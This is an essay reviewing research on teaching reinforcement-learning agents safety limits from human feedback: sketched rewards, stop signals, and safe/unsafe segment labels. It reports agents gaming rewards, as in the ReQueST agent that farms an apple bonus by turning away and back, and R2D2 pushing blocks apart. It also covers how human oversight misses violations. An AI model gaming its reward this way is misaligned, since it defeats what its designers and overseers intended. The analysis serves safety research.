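| An apple close by | 5 |
| An apple closer still | 7.5 |
| An apple very close | 10 |
| The agent too close to the edge or a red block, or falling | −10 |
| A picture too blurry to make out | 0 |

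Judges could draw the curve rising and falling smoothly as the agent approached or left an apple, but the instructions described danger as "all or nothing" and did not allow any height between −10 and 0. If the agent was near both an apple and a danger, the judge was to draw −10.

One contractor drew 500 sketches of random trajectories in eight hours. In the next round, one contractor drew 200 sketches in two hours, half for trajectories with a high predicted reward and half for trajectories with a low one. That is 700 sketches in 10 hours, or about 51 seconds each. Rahtz and colleagues also give a figure of about 90 seconds per sketch, at which 700 sketches would take 17.5 hours. By either figure, people spent far longer exploring than judging. The figures seem to apply to each arena separately, since the researchers mention 500 first-round clips in every variant, so the whole project would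 have needed more than 700 sketches.

### Problems with the sketches

The rule for blurry pictures matters for safety because the reward model learned from it to treat unclear scenes as neutral. The world model's videos were often unclear, with apples shimmering in and out of view and long sequences sometimes turning into a jumble of colours. A judge who could not tell whether the agent was at the edge had to draw 0, as for a harmless view of a wall. A more cautious rule would have let the judge mark a clip as unclear and excluded it from the training data.

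Cabi and colleagues found that their annotators largely agreed on which moments of an episode were better but often used the scale differently, so one person's 0.6 could be another's 0.8. They trained their reward model mainly on the order of the frames within each episode. Rahtz and colleagues trained theirs to reproduce the heights the contractors drew, and asked the contractors to use the same height for the same distance in every video. Only one contractor worked in each round, so differences between people could not show up within a round. The heights still varied from sketch to sketch, which Rahtz and colleagues attributed mostly to the difficulty of judging distances in unclear video.

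To find faulty sketches, the researchers also trained a small reward model, ranked the sketches by how badly the model fitted them, corrected the worst-fitting ones, and repeated this until they found no more problems. This method has the same weakness as the label check in the Atari study.

### The bonus for eating an apple

An agent that only followed the sketches would walk up to an apple and stay there, because the sketched curve is highest beside an apple and drops to zero once the apple has gone. The reward model could not detect that the agent had eaten an apple, because it scored one image at a time and eating shows only as a change between images. The researchers therefore programmed a bonus of 100 points for each time the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps.

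The agent sometimes collected this bonus without eating anything. It walked close to an apple, turned sharply away so that the predicted reward dropped, then turned back and did it again. A programmer had written this part of the agent's objective, and it had the kind of loophole that human feedback is supposed to avoid.

To choose its actions, the agent generated 128 random action sequences of 100 steps each. The world model predicted the images for each sequence, and the reward model scored them. The agent then added up the scores, including any bonus:

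$$\sum_{k=1}^{100} 0.99^{\,k-1}\, \hat r_k$$

$\hat r_k$ is the predicted reward at step $k$, and the factor 0.99 makes later steps count slightly less. The agent carried out the first 50 steps of the best sequence and then planned again. A 15-second episode took about 15 minutes on 50 machines, so the planner was far too slow for real-time control.

The sum includes a penalty for danger but no separate limit on the total penalty. A plan that stays beside the edge for all 100 steps loses at most about 63 points, while an apple eaten at step 50 is worth $100 \times 0.99^{49} \approx 61$ points. A plan that spends its first 20 steps beside the edge loses about 18 points, so if it then reaches that apple, it would score much higher than a safe plan with no apple in view. The contractors' instructions put avoiding the edge above eating apples, but the size of the apple bonus could reverse that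 order.

### Results at the cliff edge

Rahtz and colleagues compared ReQueST with R2D2, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. R2D2 received one point for each apple and lost one for each fall. It learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times first. Larger penalties of 5 and 10 points stopped it from learning the task.

Training with ReQueST involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls, all of them caused by contractors exploring the arena. The researchers had not tried very hard to prevent them and suggest that incentives to be careful could bring the number close to zero. The trained agent rarely fell and ate two of the three apples on average, which made it safer than R2D2 but worse at the task. An agent that moved at random ate one apple and fell in about half of its episodes.

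Some contractors had fallen, so the world model's training data included real falls. To test whether these were necessary, the researchers removed every trajectory with an unsafe state, trained a new world model, collected new sketches and trained new reward models. The resulting agent was about as safe as the original. This is plausible because the judges marked the area near the edge as −10, so the reward model could learn to penalise going there without an example of a fall.

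The range of 3 to 20 compares only accidents. ReQueST also needed 170 hours of human labour, while R2D2 needed none. The count excludes any falls during the search for good settings. The researchers could not predict an agent's performance from the reward model's test error, so they chose the settings by running agents in the game itself. They acknowledge that this would not work for a real-world task, where each trial could cause an accident. R2D2 went through a similar search, so any such falls are uncounted for both methods.

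The study also did not compare ReQueST with other ways of learning safely from people, such as a Blocker trained on human interventions. The results show that ReQueST beats unprotected trial and error, which is an easy baseline to beat for a method that used 160 hours of careful human exploration.

### Results with the blocks

In the dangerous blocks version, R2D2 barely learned the task. It pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, which kept its reward high until the end of the episode whether or not it ate any apples. Only ReQueST with sketches produced an agent capable of the task. It touched the blocks more often than it fell off the cliff in the cliff version, and Rahtz and colleagues attribute this to the blocks being hard to avoid in the smaller arenas.

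The ReQueST agent also had the advantage that it gained nothing by moving the blocks, because its reward came from a reward model that scored images. R2D2 received its reward through the blocks, so it had an incentive to move them. The judges' negative marks only had to stop the ReQueST agent from bumping into a block on its way to an apple. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether human disapproval can restrain an agent that would gain from tampering.

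### Sketches against three-way labels

The researchers also ran the whole procedure with the simpler labels from 2019. The contractors marked each moment "good" when the agent ate an apple, "unsafe" when it was near the edge or a block, and "neutral" otherwise. At the cliff edge, the resulting agent could barely eat one apple consistently. It also did poorly in the arenas with blocks.

Only about 10 of the 500 random trajectories showed an apple being eaten, so the labels gave the reward model few examples of the task. Sketches gave it some information from every frame with an apple in view, because the curve rose as the agent came closer. Rahtz and colleagues also suspect that the search for extreme trajectories worked badly with labels, since a small change to the actions rarely changes whether the agent eats an apple. Their reward models trained on labels were too poor for them to test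 this.

This comparison doesn't show that sketches are a better safety signal. For danger, the two forms gave almost the same information, since a sketch was either at −10 or not. The sketches did better because they rewarded progress towards an apple, while the labels rewarded only the moment of eating. A fourth label for "getting closer to an apple" might have removed much of the difference, but the researchers did not try one. The sketches were also used with the programmed bonus, which gave the agent a large reward for eating that did not depend on the judge's curve.

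More sketches of the same kind would probably not have helped much. When the researchers trained reward models on parts of the data, the agent's performance levelled off after about 250 sketches. The world model improved gradually with more recordings, but the researchers thought the remaining blur came more from its design than from the amount of data.

### How much the judges decided

Rahtz and colleagues decided in advance that the edge and the blocks were dangerous, and told the judges to mark both. The judges had to recognise the situation in a low-resolution video and decide how close was "too close". The study therefore tests whether people can apply a given rule to imagined behaviour accurately enough for a network to learn it, but not whether people's own sense of danger can replace a rule that nobody has written.

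Different judges might well have drawn the line at different distances from the edge. A cautious judge would produce an agent that stays well away from the edge, perhaps missing an apple, while a lenient judge's agent would walk right along it. The researchers did not measure this, because they did not have several people sketch the same clips.

For each arena, the researchers trained three reward models from the same sketches with different seeds, and evaluated each one five times, for 100 episodes each time. These 1,500 episodes show how much the result depends on chance in the computation, but not how much it depends on who made the judgements, because every run used the same contractors' judgements.

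### What the method needs from a task

ReQueST depends on people who can explore safely, and Rahtz and colleagues doubt that enough such people exist for every task. Twenty people could walk around an arena in parallel after reading a page of instructions, but few people can fly a helicopter, and fewer can perform aerobatics with one. The world model would not learn how a helicopter behaves in a loop from ordinary safe flying, so experts would have to demonstrate the manoeuvres. The researchers also call the work extremely monotonous, and during one round the contractors reported mild motion sickness from delays in the interface.

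The method works best when there are warning signs before the harm. A judge can mark an agent's approach to a cliff as dangerous, but a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe until it lets go. Rahtz and colleagues suggest that the world model could perhaps learn what happens to dropped cups from plastic ones, if it generalises to porcelain. An agent that stays close to the rewarded behaviour, with its gripper shut, might avoid dropping the cup without any warning. Staying close to that behaviour would not have been enough in the arenas with blocks, where the danger lay between the agent and the apples.

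The judge also has to recognise danger in the video. Falls and collisions with a red block are easy to recognise. Rahtz and colleagues expect people to recognise danger in present-day tasks, but not necessarily with future systems, which may find ways of tampering that people cannot see.

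## Deciding when to stop an agent

The judges in the Atari experiments had to catch only the last move before a catastrophe. A supervisor who can end a run at any moment has to look further ahead, because stopping too late allows the harm and stopping too early loses the agent's progress. *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek, 2023) gives a formula for how a person might make this decision. An agent can use such a formula, along with when it was stopped, to infer where the danger probably lies.

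### A formula for the judge's caution

In this setting the agent can see its reward but does not know which states are dangerous. The judge watches and may stop the run at any step, which sends the agent back to its starting state. The probability that the judge stops the agent in state $s$ is

$$P(\text{stop} \mid s, \pi) = 1 - \exp\left(-\alpha\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\right]\right)$$

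The cost $c(s_t,a_t)$ measures how dangerous the agent's action will be $t$ steps from now. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant danger count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over everything that might happen if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The probability of a stop is zero when there is no danger ahead and approaches 1 as the expected danger grows.

Suppose an agent is heading straight for a single hazard of size 1, five steps away, and $\alpha$ is 1. A judge with a discount of 0.9 counts the danger as $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ and stops the agent at this step with probability $1 - e^{-0.59} \approx 0.45$. A judge with a discount of 0.7 counts the danger as only 0.17 and stops the agent with probability 0.15. Once the agent reaches the hazard, the danger is no longer discounted, so both judges stop the agent with probability 0.63. Doubling $\alpha$ makes both judges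 more likely to stop the agent at any distance, and it raises the first judge's probability at five steps from 0.45 to 0.69.

The discount therefore describes how far ahead a judge looks, and $\alpha$ how readily they act on what they foresee. *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback* (Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin, 2023), a poster on the same study, calls $\alpha$ the supervisor's "worriedness".

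The judge decides at every step whether to stop the agent, so the total chance of a stop grows as the agent approaches the hazard. If the decisions are independent and the agent starts far away, a judge with a discount of 0.9 will have stopped half of the runs by the time the agent is 25 steps from the hazard. A judge with a discount of 0.7 will not have stopped half of the runs until the agent is 4 steps away.

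The formula uses the policy the judge believes the agent is following. If the judge thinks the agent has an even chance of turning away in time, the expected danger in the example halves and the first judge's probability falls from 0.45 to 0.26. Two equally cautious people can therefore disagree about the same agent in the same position if only one of them has seen it swerve before.

### Working back from stops and silence

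The agent records the state in which each stop occurred and the policy it was following. It also records when no stop came. The paper describes this second record as the runs that the judge let finish, but in the poster's algorithm it contains every step at which the judge did not intervene, including those leading up to a stop.

The agent then estimates the danger by Bayesian inference, starting from a prior, or initial belief, that puts most of the weight on small dangers. For any candidate set of danger values, the formula gives the probability of the recorded stops and silences, and the agent shifts its belief towards the values that make the record most probable. There are too many candidates to check, so the agent samples them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which makes random changes to the values and tends to keep those that fit the record better. A neural network describes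 every state by a list of features, and the agent learns how much danger to associate with each feature, so a stop in one place also affects its estimate for similar places.

One silence from the judge is weak evidence that a position is safe, but repeated silences add up to strong evidence. Suppose a position is equally likely to be harmless or five steps from the hazard described above, and the judge has a discount of 0.9. The judge always stays silent if the position is harmless and stays silent 55% of the time if it is not. One silence lowers the probability of a hazard from 50% to 36%, and ten silences at the same position lower it to about 0.3%.

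A stop is much stronger evidence. The formula gives a harmless position zero probability of a stop, so a single stop means the position cannot be harmless. The formula does not allow for a judge who presses the button by accident or loses patience, so the agent has to attribute even those stops to some danger ahead.

The agent also has to assume a value of $\alpha$ and a discount for the judge. Only the product of $\alpha$ and the danger affects the stops, so a judge who is twice as worried about hazards half as large would produce the same record. If the real judge is twice as worried as the agent assumes, every estimated danger will be twice as large as it should be. Poletti and colleagues subtract the estimated danger from the reward and do not set a separate limit on it, so the assumed $\alpha$ affects how much reward the agent will give up to avoid a hazard. A wrong discount makes the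 agent misplace the danger. If the judge typically stops the agent 25 steps before a hazard and the agent assumes a horizon of four, it will look for the hazard too close to where it was stopped.

### Training on generated stops

Poletti and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for research on safe learning. A simple agent moved around a flat area with one goal and five fixed hazards. A simulated judge gave stops according to the formula, with $\alpha = 1$ and a discount of 0.8.

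The researchers first trained an agent for 500 rounds to reach the goal as fast as possible, without teaching it to avoid the hazards. The agent then had 100 interactions with the simulated judge, which gave 10 signals in each, 1,000 in total, to speed up learning. The researchers compared this agent with three others trained only to reach the goal, for 500, 2,500 and 5,500 rounds, and averaged the results over ten episodes of 10,000 steps.

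The agent that had learned from stops ran into fewer hazards and earned about five times as much reward as the best of the other three. Its caution probably increased its reward because the simulator reset the environment whenever an agent reached a hazard, so a less cautious agent kept losing its progress.

The comparison shows that the stops contained usable information about the hazards, but not that stopping agents is a good use of a judge's time, because the other agents had received no safety training. A fairer comparison would have been with an agent trained with a Blocker or with a fixed penalty for each collision. The simulated judge also followed the same formula that the agent used to interpret the stops, which no person will do exactly.

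### One hundred volunteers and nine videos

To test whether people's decisions match the formula, Poletti and colleagues ran an online survey with 100 volunteers. Each volunteer watched nine videos of an agent trained only to reach the goal. Each video covered 5,000 time steps and contained at most one collision. The goal and the hazards were always in the same places, but the agent started from a different position each time. The volunteers said whether they would stop the agent and, if so, at which time step.

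The researchers then calculated when the formula would stop the agent in the same videos, using discounts of 0.98, 0.97, 0.9 and 0.7 and keeping $\alpha$ at 1. They published this comparison for the first four videos. In all but the second, the median time the volunteers chose was close to at least one of the formula's times.

This test is lenient because the formula had four chances to come close in each video, one for each discount, and a discount that fits one video may not fit another. A stricter test would choose the discount using some of the videos and predict the stops in the rest. The comparison also uses medians, which can match even when individual volunteers differ widely. The three-page paper leaves the analysis of individual volunteers to an extended technical report, so it doesn't show whether each person has a stable level of caution, which matters for an agent that learns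 from a single supervisor.

Naming a time step in a recording is also easier than pressing a button during a live run, where reaction time makes every stop a little late.

The simulation shows that an agent can learn from stops that follow the formula, and the survey shows that people's stops roughly match it in three of four videos. No agent was trained on the volunteers' answers, so whether an agent can learn the hazards from people's own stops remains untested. The effect of the labelling mistakes in Road Runner is a reason not to assume that it can.

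### Looking back as well as ahead

The formula depends only on where the agent is now and what it will probably do next. Later robot studies suggest that people also respond to what has just happened. The simulated judge that Teegavarapu and colleagues built from their participants' interventions checks whether the robot's estimated prospects have improved by at least a threshold amount over a fixed number of steps. It intervenes with one probability if they have and another if they haven't.

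Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, reached a similar conclusion with more people. They used recordings of 120 participants who watched a robot arm put shapes into holes of the matching colour and made 3,585 corrections by pushing the arm. They trained a neural network to predict from the robot's motion whether and when a person would step in. The network did better with seven features of the motion, such as whether the arm was moving towards the goal and whether its direction was steady, than with the single measure of efficiency used in earlier models. No single feature accounted for most of the improvement.

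Many participants waited until the robot had almost finished, and corrections from the early part of the movement made up only 6.5% of the data. For corrections made before the last tenth of the movement, timing helped the researchers infer the person's intended target from the first moments of the push. When they included corrections from the last tenth, using timing made the inference worse than using only the push's position and direction. The timing of a last-moment stop may also be unhelpful, since such a stop shows where the danger is but little about how far ahead the judge saw it.

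People also differ in what they wait for before stepping in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising a mobile robot relied on clear signs, such as the robot coming to a halt. Experienced operators gave it more time and stepped in when they noticed inefficiency or failure. One participant allowed the robot a certain amount of time to sort out a problem, a rule that doesn't take danger into account.

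People sometimes look ahead when deciding to stop an agent, as Poletti and colleagues assumed. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), a study of people using programs that operate websites for them, reports that users sometimes stopped the program before it had done anything wrong, to prevent a mistake they could not undo. They did this particularly in tasks they had already had to repeat because of earlier errors.

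Experience with a competent agent can lead people to stop it earlier, whereas the formula predicts that a judge who trusts the agent expects less danger and stops it later. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a shape-sorting robot that was set to succeed in either 25% or 75% of its attempts. When the robot took short, efficient paths, people corrected the better robot earlier, with 14% of its path left, compared with 5% for the worse one. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Nothing in the task was dangerous, and the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks because the test treated some 1,950 corrections as independent although they came from only 60 people.

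### What a judge's silence means

The same experiment also measured how often people let a failure pass, but the published figures are hard to reconcile. Each participant watched 64 attempts, and the worse robot was set to fail in 48 of them. The paper reports that people missed 11.3% of the worse robot's failures, and that failures made up 4.1% of the attempts they left alone. Missing 11.3% of 48 failures means letting about five through. Participants also left alone nearly all of the 16 successes, so failures would make up about a quarter of the attempts they left alone, rather than 4.1%.

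The figures fit if the paper has swapped the two measures. If people missed 4.1% of 48 failures, they missed two, and two out of about 18 uncorrected attempts is 11%. The better robot's figures, 2.8% and 7.1%, also fit if swapped. In that case, people missed a larger share of the better robot's failures, as the researchers had originally expected, and the paper's conclusion that people withhold necessary corrections from incompetent robots would be reversed.

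The example also shows that silence is weaker evidence of success when the agent fails more often. On the corrected reading, people were slightly more alert with the worse robot, yet about one in nine of the attempts they left uncorrected was a failure, compared with one in 36 for the better robot. An algorithm that treats every silence as equal approval ignores this difference.

Researchers have interpreted a supervisor's silence in different ways. Poletti and colleagues treat it as weak evidence that adds up. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, assume that the supervisor considers everything a robot does before an emergency stop to be safe. Their robot learns its safety limits from the direction in which the supervisor nudges it, such as left or right. The method makes no assumption about the exact timing of a nudge, so it does not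 need a model of the supervisor's caution. But the supervisor must be watching and react before the robot crosses the limit, since a late emergency stop would mark unsafe behaviour as safe.

Outside the laboratory, a supervisor who doesn't intervene may not be watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks for approval before each action. New users let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent, but in a different way. The figures do not measure how many of the uninterrupted turns anyone was watching.

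Users may also have interrupted for reasons other than safety. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In another 7% of cases, users already had enough help to continue alone. Claude itself sorted the reasons, and some of the corrections may have prevented harm. A learning algorithm that used the formula on these interruptions would still treat many stops unrelated to danger as signs of it, unless users could also say why they stopped the agent.

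## Marking segments safe or unsafe with a program as judge

When a person stops an agent, the danger usually lies just ahead of that moment. A safety label on a recorded segment doesn't show which step led to the label, and finding that step is called the *credit assignment* problem. Chirra and colleagues designed a method for this problem called RLSF ("reinforcement learning from safety feedback") and tested it with a simulated judge.

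### From one verdict to a cost for every step

RLSF repeats two stages. In the first, the agent runs its current policy, and the judge marks each segment of selected trajectories safe or unsafe. In the second, a neural network learns a cost function from these labels, and a standard constrained algorithm improves the policy using the learned cost in place of the unknown true one. The cost of a step is either 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe).

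For each step, the network estimates the probability $p$ that the step is safe. The judge has to reject a segment that contains even one unsafe step, so a segment of $k$ steps is safe only if every step is:

$$P(\text{segment safe}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_k$$

The obvious way to train the network is to maximize the probability it assigns to the judge's verdicts. For a rejected segment, this means raising $1 - p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k$, the probability that at least one step is unsafe.

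The approach fails on long segments. Suppose an untrained network gives every step of a 500-step segment a 99% chance of being safe. The chance that the whole segment is safe is then $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. If the judge rejected the segment, the network has already predicted the verdict almost perfectly without identifying a single unsafe step, so training changes little. If the network instead gives every step a probability of being safe very close to 100%, the same rejection produces an enormous correction. When Chirra and colleagues tried this with one verdict per trajectory, the corrections quickly shrank to nothing or became extremely large.

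They therefore replaced the expression for rejected segments:

$$1 - p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k \quad \longrightarrow \quad (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_k)$$

The left side is the probability that at least one step is unsafe. The right side is the probability that all steps are unsafe. This is wrong for most real segments but much easier to train on, because its logarithm splits into one term per step. In effect, every step receives its segment's label, and the network learns to classify individual steps from labels, some of which are wrong.

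The researchers prove that the new loss, the quantity that training minimizes, is never smaller than the original one, so a low new loss guarantees a low original loss. But the new loss often cannot get low. The true cost function fits every verdict perfectly, yet its new loss is infinite if a rejected segment contains even one harmless step, because the function gives that step no chance of being unsafe while the step is labeled unsafe.

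What the network learns instead is a proportion. Let $d_g$ be how often a state and action appear in segments the judge accepted, and $d_b$ how often they appear in segments the judge rejected. The part of the loss that concerns them is $-d_g \log p - d_b \log(1-p)$, which is smallest at

$$p = \frac{d_g}{d_g + d_b}$$

RLSF gives the step a cost of 1 if this share is below one half and a cost of 0 otherwise.

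The rule can mark a harmless step unsafe. Suppose the driving agent passes a petrol station on ten drives, and the judge gives one verdict per drive. The judge rejects seven of the drives because the agent cuts in front of somebody a few streets later. The share of safe verdicts for passing the station is then 3/(3 + 7) = 0.3, so RLSF marks that step unsafe. If the agent passes the station on ten more drives and the judge rejects only two of them, the share rises to 11/20 = 0.55 and RLSF no longer marks the step unsafe.

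The correction depends on the agent still going that way, and an agent that has learned to avoid the petrol station collects no evidence that it is safe. Chirra and colleagues suspect that this loop helped make agents too cautious when training kept only the most recent 100,000 or so labelled steps, about two rounds of data. Shorter segments reduce the error because fewer harmless steps share a segment with a dangerous one. The error is certain to disappear only when each segment is a single step, which brings back the labelling work that segments were meant to save.

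### A guarantee that needs a perfect judge

These mistakes all mark safe steps as unsafe. The judge always rejects a segment that contains a truly unsafe step, so such a step never appears in an accepted segment. Its $d_g$ and its share are therefore zero, and RLSF always marks it unsafe. The learned cost is then never lower than the true cost, so a policy that stays within the limit under the learned cost also stays within it under the true cost.

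The proof requires that the judge never accept a segment containing an unsafe step, and that the feedback cover every state that matters, since the share is 0/0 for a state nobody has labelled. The paper states the second condition explicitly. The first is implicit in the line of the proof that sets $d_g$ to zero for unsafe states.

A person will sometimes miss a violation. Suppose an unsafe state appears once in each of three segments, and the judge independently misses 20% of violations. RLSF marks the state safe if the judge accepts at least two of the three segments:

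$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.096 + 0.008 \approx 10\%$$

More labels help if the misses are rare and independent. They don't help with a kind of danger that the judge misses more often than not, such as a cyclist half hidden behind a van:

| Violations the judge misses | Chance of marking the state safe after 3 appearances | After 11 appearances |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% |

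In the second row, more labels make the wrong answer more certain. Because the cutoff is one half, an error rate that looks tolerable on average can still leave one danger permanently marked as safe.

The coverage condition is just as hard to meet. A simulator with continuous positions and speeds has more states than anyone can label, so the network has to generalise from labelled states to similar unlabelled ones. The proof does not guarantee that it will do so cautiously.

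### Fourteen tasks and a script

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 robot tasks and three driving scenarios, with six seeds each. In seven of the robot tasks, the agent had to stay inside a zone or below a set speed, with a cost limit of zero. In the other four, it had to reach a goal or push a block to one among obstacles, with a cost limit of 35 or 40 per episode. The driving scenarios were a blocked road, a lane change, and overtaking on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. A script computed every safe or unsafe label from the simulator's cost function.

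The main comparison was with the same constrained algorithm given the true cost. By the researchers' count, RLSF earned at least about 80% of that algorithm's reward in seven of the 11 robot tasks. They compared RLSF's average over six seeds with the other algorithm's single best run, which probably makes the gap look larger than it is. In most of the tasks with a limit of zero, RLSF agents broke the rule in 0.3% of steps or fewer, and the worst rate reported was 1.9%. In a task where a simulated car had to reach goals among obstacles, RLSF slightly exceeded the limit of 40, at 41.25, but so did the algorithm with the true cost. Two rival methods, which learned by imitating accepted trajectories and avoiding rejected ones, did worse overall even though they received a verdict on every trajectory.

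In the zero-limit tasks, the judge gave one verdict per episode of 500 or 1,000 steps, and RLSF needed between about 650 and 4,200 verdicts per task. At one minute per verdict, a person would need about 70 hours for the task with the most verdicts.

In the tasks with obstacles, however, the agent touched an obstacle only briefly, and one verdict on a 1,000-step episode was not enough for the algorithm to find the moment of contact. In driving, an untrained agent was so unsafe that the judge would have had to reject every long segment. The researchers therefore used segments of one step for all of these tasks. In the most demanding one, the script judged about 7,900 trajectories of 1,000 steps, or 7.9 million steps. At one second per step, a person would need 274 eight-hour days to judge them all.

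RLSF greatly reduced labelling in tasks where the danger was a simple boundary or speed limit, but hardly reduced it in the tasks most like driving on an ordinary road. The paper lists the reliance on step-level feedback among its limitations.

A learned cost function can be used to train more than one agent. The researchers trained it on a simple point-shaped robot, without any information about the robot's own body, and then used it to train Doggo, a robot that is much harder to control. On the task with obstacles, Doggo's average cost was 37 with the transferred cost function and 41 with the true one, against a limit of 40. Its reward was somewhat lower with the transferred function. These results come from three seeds.

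They also tried raising the cost limit slightly to offset the excessive caution, and the agent earned more reward in the task where they tested this. But the safety guarantee holds only if the increase in the limit is no larger than the overestimate, which nobody knows in advance.

Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is often noisy and ask for experiments with people. Another group has collected safety labels from people in simulated driving.

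### When nobody knows the limit

RLSF assumes that the limit $c_{\max}$ is already set. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) drops this assumption. Its example is a driver who leaves the lane to avoid a pothole. Leaving the lane may be fine at low speed but unacceptable at high speed on a clear road, so neither its cost nor the total cost allowed for a trip is a fixed number. A person may still be able to judge whether the whole trip was acceptable.

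TraCeS keeps two assumptions. The judge must apply a reasonably consistent rule, and a violation must be irreversible, so an unacceptable run cannot become acceptable again. The second assumption lets a judge label a run at checkpoints. If a run is acceptable at step 20 and unacceptable at step 40, the violation happened in between.

A network reads the run step by step, keeps a summary of what has happened so far, and gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors up to a step is the predicted probability that the run is still acceptable. If one step has a factor of 0.2 and all the others have 1, the prediction for the run is 0.2, and the drop is attributed to that step. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor, about 1.6 for a factor of 0.2, and the costs add up along the run. Because the network keeps a summary, the same swerve can have a low cost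 the first time and a high cost the tenth time, whereas an RLSF cost depends only on the current state and action.

This resembles the product of probabilities that RLSF had to abandon. Low and colleagues train on it directly, setting a minimum value for each factor so that long products do not underflow to zero. The checkpoints also give the network shorter stretches to learn from.

TraCeS users choose a desired acceptance rate instead of a cost limit, and the researchers chose 90%. The agent must then keep its average total cost below $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.105$, which is stricter than requiring an average predicted acceptance of 90%. Suppose an agent clearly fails one run in ten, and the network gives that run a 0.1% chance of passing and the other nine a 100% chance. The average predicted acceptance is 90%, but the average cost is about 0.69, more than six times the limit. For the same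 average acceptance, the cost rises as the predictions become more spread out.

The TraCeS experiments covered 12 simulated tasks with eight seeds each. A program checked each run every 20 steps in most tasks and every five in the rest, and labelled the run unacceptable once its hidden cost exceeded 25. TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 in all 12 tasks. A simpler method that tried to learn the cost and the limit as separate numbers exceeded 25 in seven. RLSF, which had to be given the limit, could run on eight of the tasks and stayed below 25 in seven. In five of those its cost was under 6, which fits its tendency to overestimate danger. TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF in six of the eight and needed fewer labelled runs in six.

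With only 1,000 labelled runs per task, TraCeS stayed below 25 in every task, though it earned less reward. A 1,000-step run with a checkpoint every 20 steps needs 50 verdicts, so 1,000 runs need 50,000. A person could supply the same information with less work by marking the stretch in which a run became unacceptable. The published counts also leave out the labelled runs from an existing dataset that the researchers used to train the network beforehand. When they skipped this earlier training in four tasks, the agents earned less reward but stayed within the limit.

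A single label at the end of each run was harder to learn from. With 5,000 such labels, the average cost was well below 25 in two of four tasks, slightly above it in the third, and 51 in the fourth. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) addresses a related problem, using recorded data in which a safety monitor ended every unsafe run. Each unsafe run therefore has one cost label, at the point where it stopped, and the method spreads that label back over the earlier steps.

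The agent's target was for 90% of runs to be acceptable, but the benchmark tables give the average cost, not the share of acceptable runs. In one task the average was 24.7, close enough to the limit that a large share of runs could have exceeded it.

The labelling rule also suits a program better than a person. A script can accept a run with 25 units of cost and reject one with 26, but a person watching a robot will not notice whether it ran slightly too fast for 25 steps or 26.

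### One annotator and 100 runs

Low and colleagues ran one small test with a single human annotator. A simulated two-legged robot had to stay upright for 150 steps, and the annotator marked a run as a violation if the robot fell. The researchers switched off the ordinary reward, so the agent learned from the labels alone. Each method received 100 labelled runs per seed, with three seeds. Afterwards the annotator watched ten new runs per seed without knowing which method had produced them.

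The robot trained with TraCeS stayed upright in 20 of these 30 runs (67%), against 15 of 30 (50%) for RLSF and 10 of 30 (33%) for the simpler method. Even if the 30 runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of five runs between two equally good methods in about one comparison in five. The order of the three methods is plausible, but the test is too small to confirm that TraCeS is better than RLSF.

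The test shows that the method can learn something from a person's labels. It provides little evidence about judgements of acceptability, because a fall is easy to see and a programmer could probably have written code to detect one from the angle of the robot's body. No second annotator labelled the same runs.

### Choosing which runs to show

Both methods show the judge only some of the agent's runs. RLSF shows a trajectory if it contains enough new states. To check whether a state is new, the computer multiplies it by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results. Similar states usually give the same string of signs, so the computer can count how often the judge has been shown a similar state. The number of new states falls as the policy stabilizes, and so does the number of questions to the judge.

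Chirra and colleagues compared RLSF's novelty rule with four alternatives, which combined two ways of choosing trajectories (at random, or where the network was least certain) with two schedules (the same number each round, or fewer as training went on). The novelty rule selected about 1,950 trajectories on average, and each alternative had a budget of 2,000. The novelty rule did best. Among the alternatives, choosing by uncertainty was better than choosing at random, and selecting more trajectories early was better than spreading them evenly. These results are averages over only three seeds.

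Choosing clips for comparison may call for a different rule. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested several on a simulated four-legged robot, with ten runs each and preferences from a simulated judge. Choosing the pairs that the reward model was least sure about worked best, while choosing pairs to cover the widest range of behaviour was no better than choosing at random. Novelty is closer to coverage than to uncertainty, although Chirra and colleagues regard it as a way to find where the network is uncertain, and they found that the network was less accurate on novel trajectories.

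TraCeS picks the runs whose predicted total cost is most uncertain relative to its size. With 1,000 labelled runs, it met the limit in all 12 tasks, and a version that picked runs at random met it in 10. Most other differences between the two versions were small compared with the variation between seeds.

Mistakes by the judge cause problems for both rules. RLSF stops counting a state as new once the judge has seen it, so the judge sees it again only if it appears in a trajectory with enough new states. Chirra and colleagues expect an agent that underestimates a danger to visit it, receive feedback and correct the estimate. But under the novelty rule a visit doesn't guarantee feedback, so a violation that the judge initially missed may stay marked as safe.

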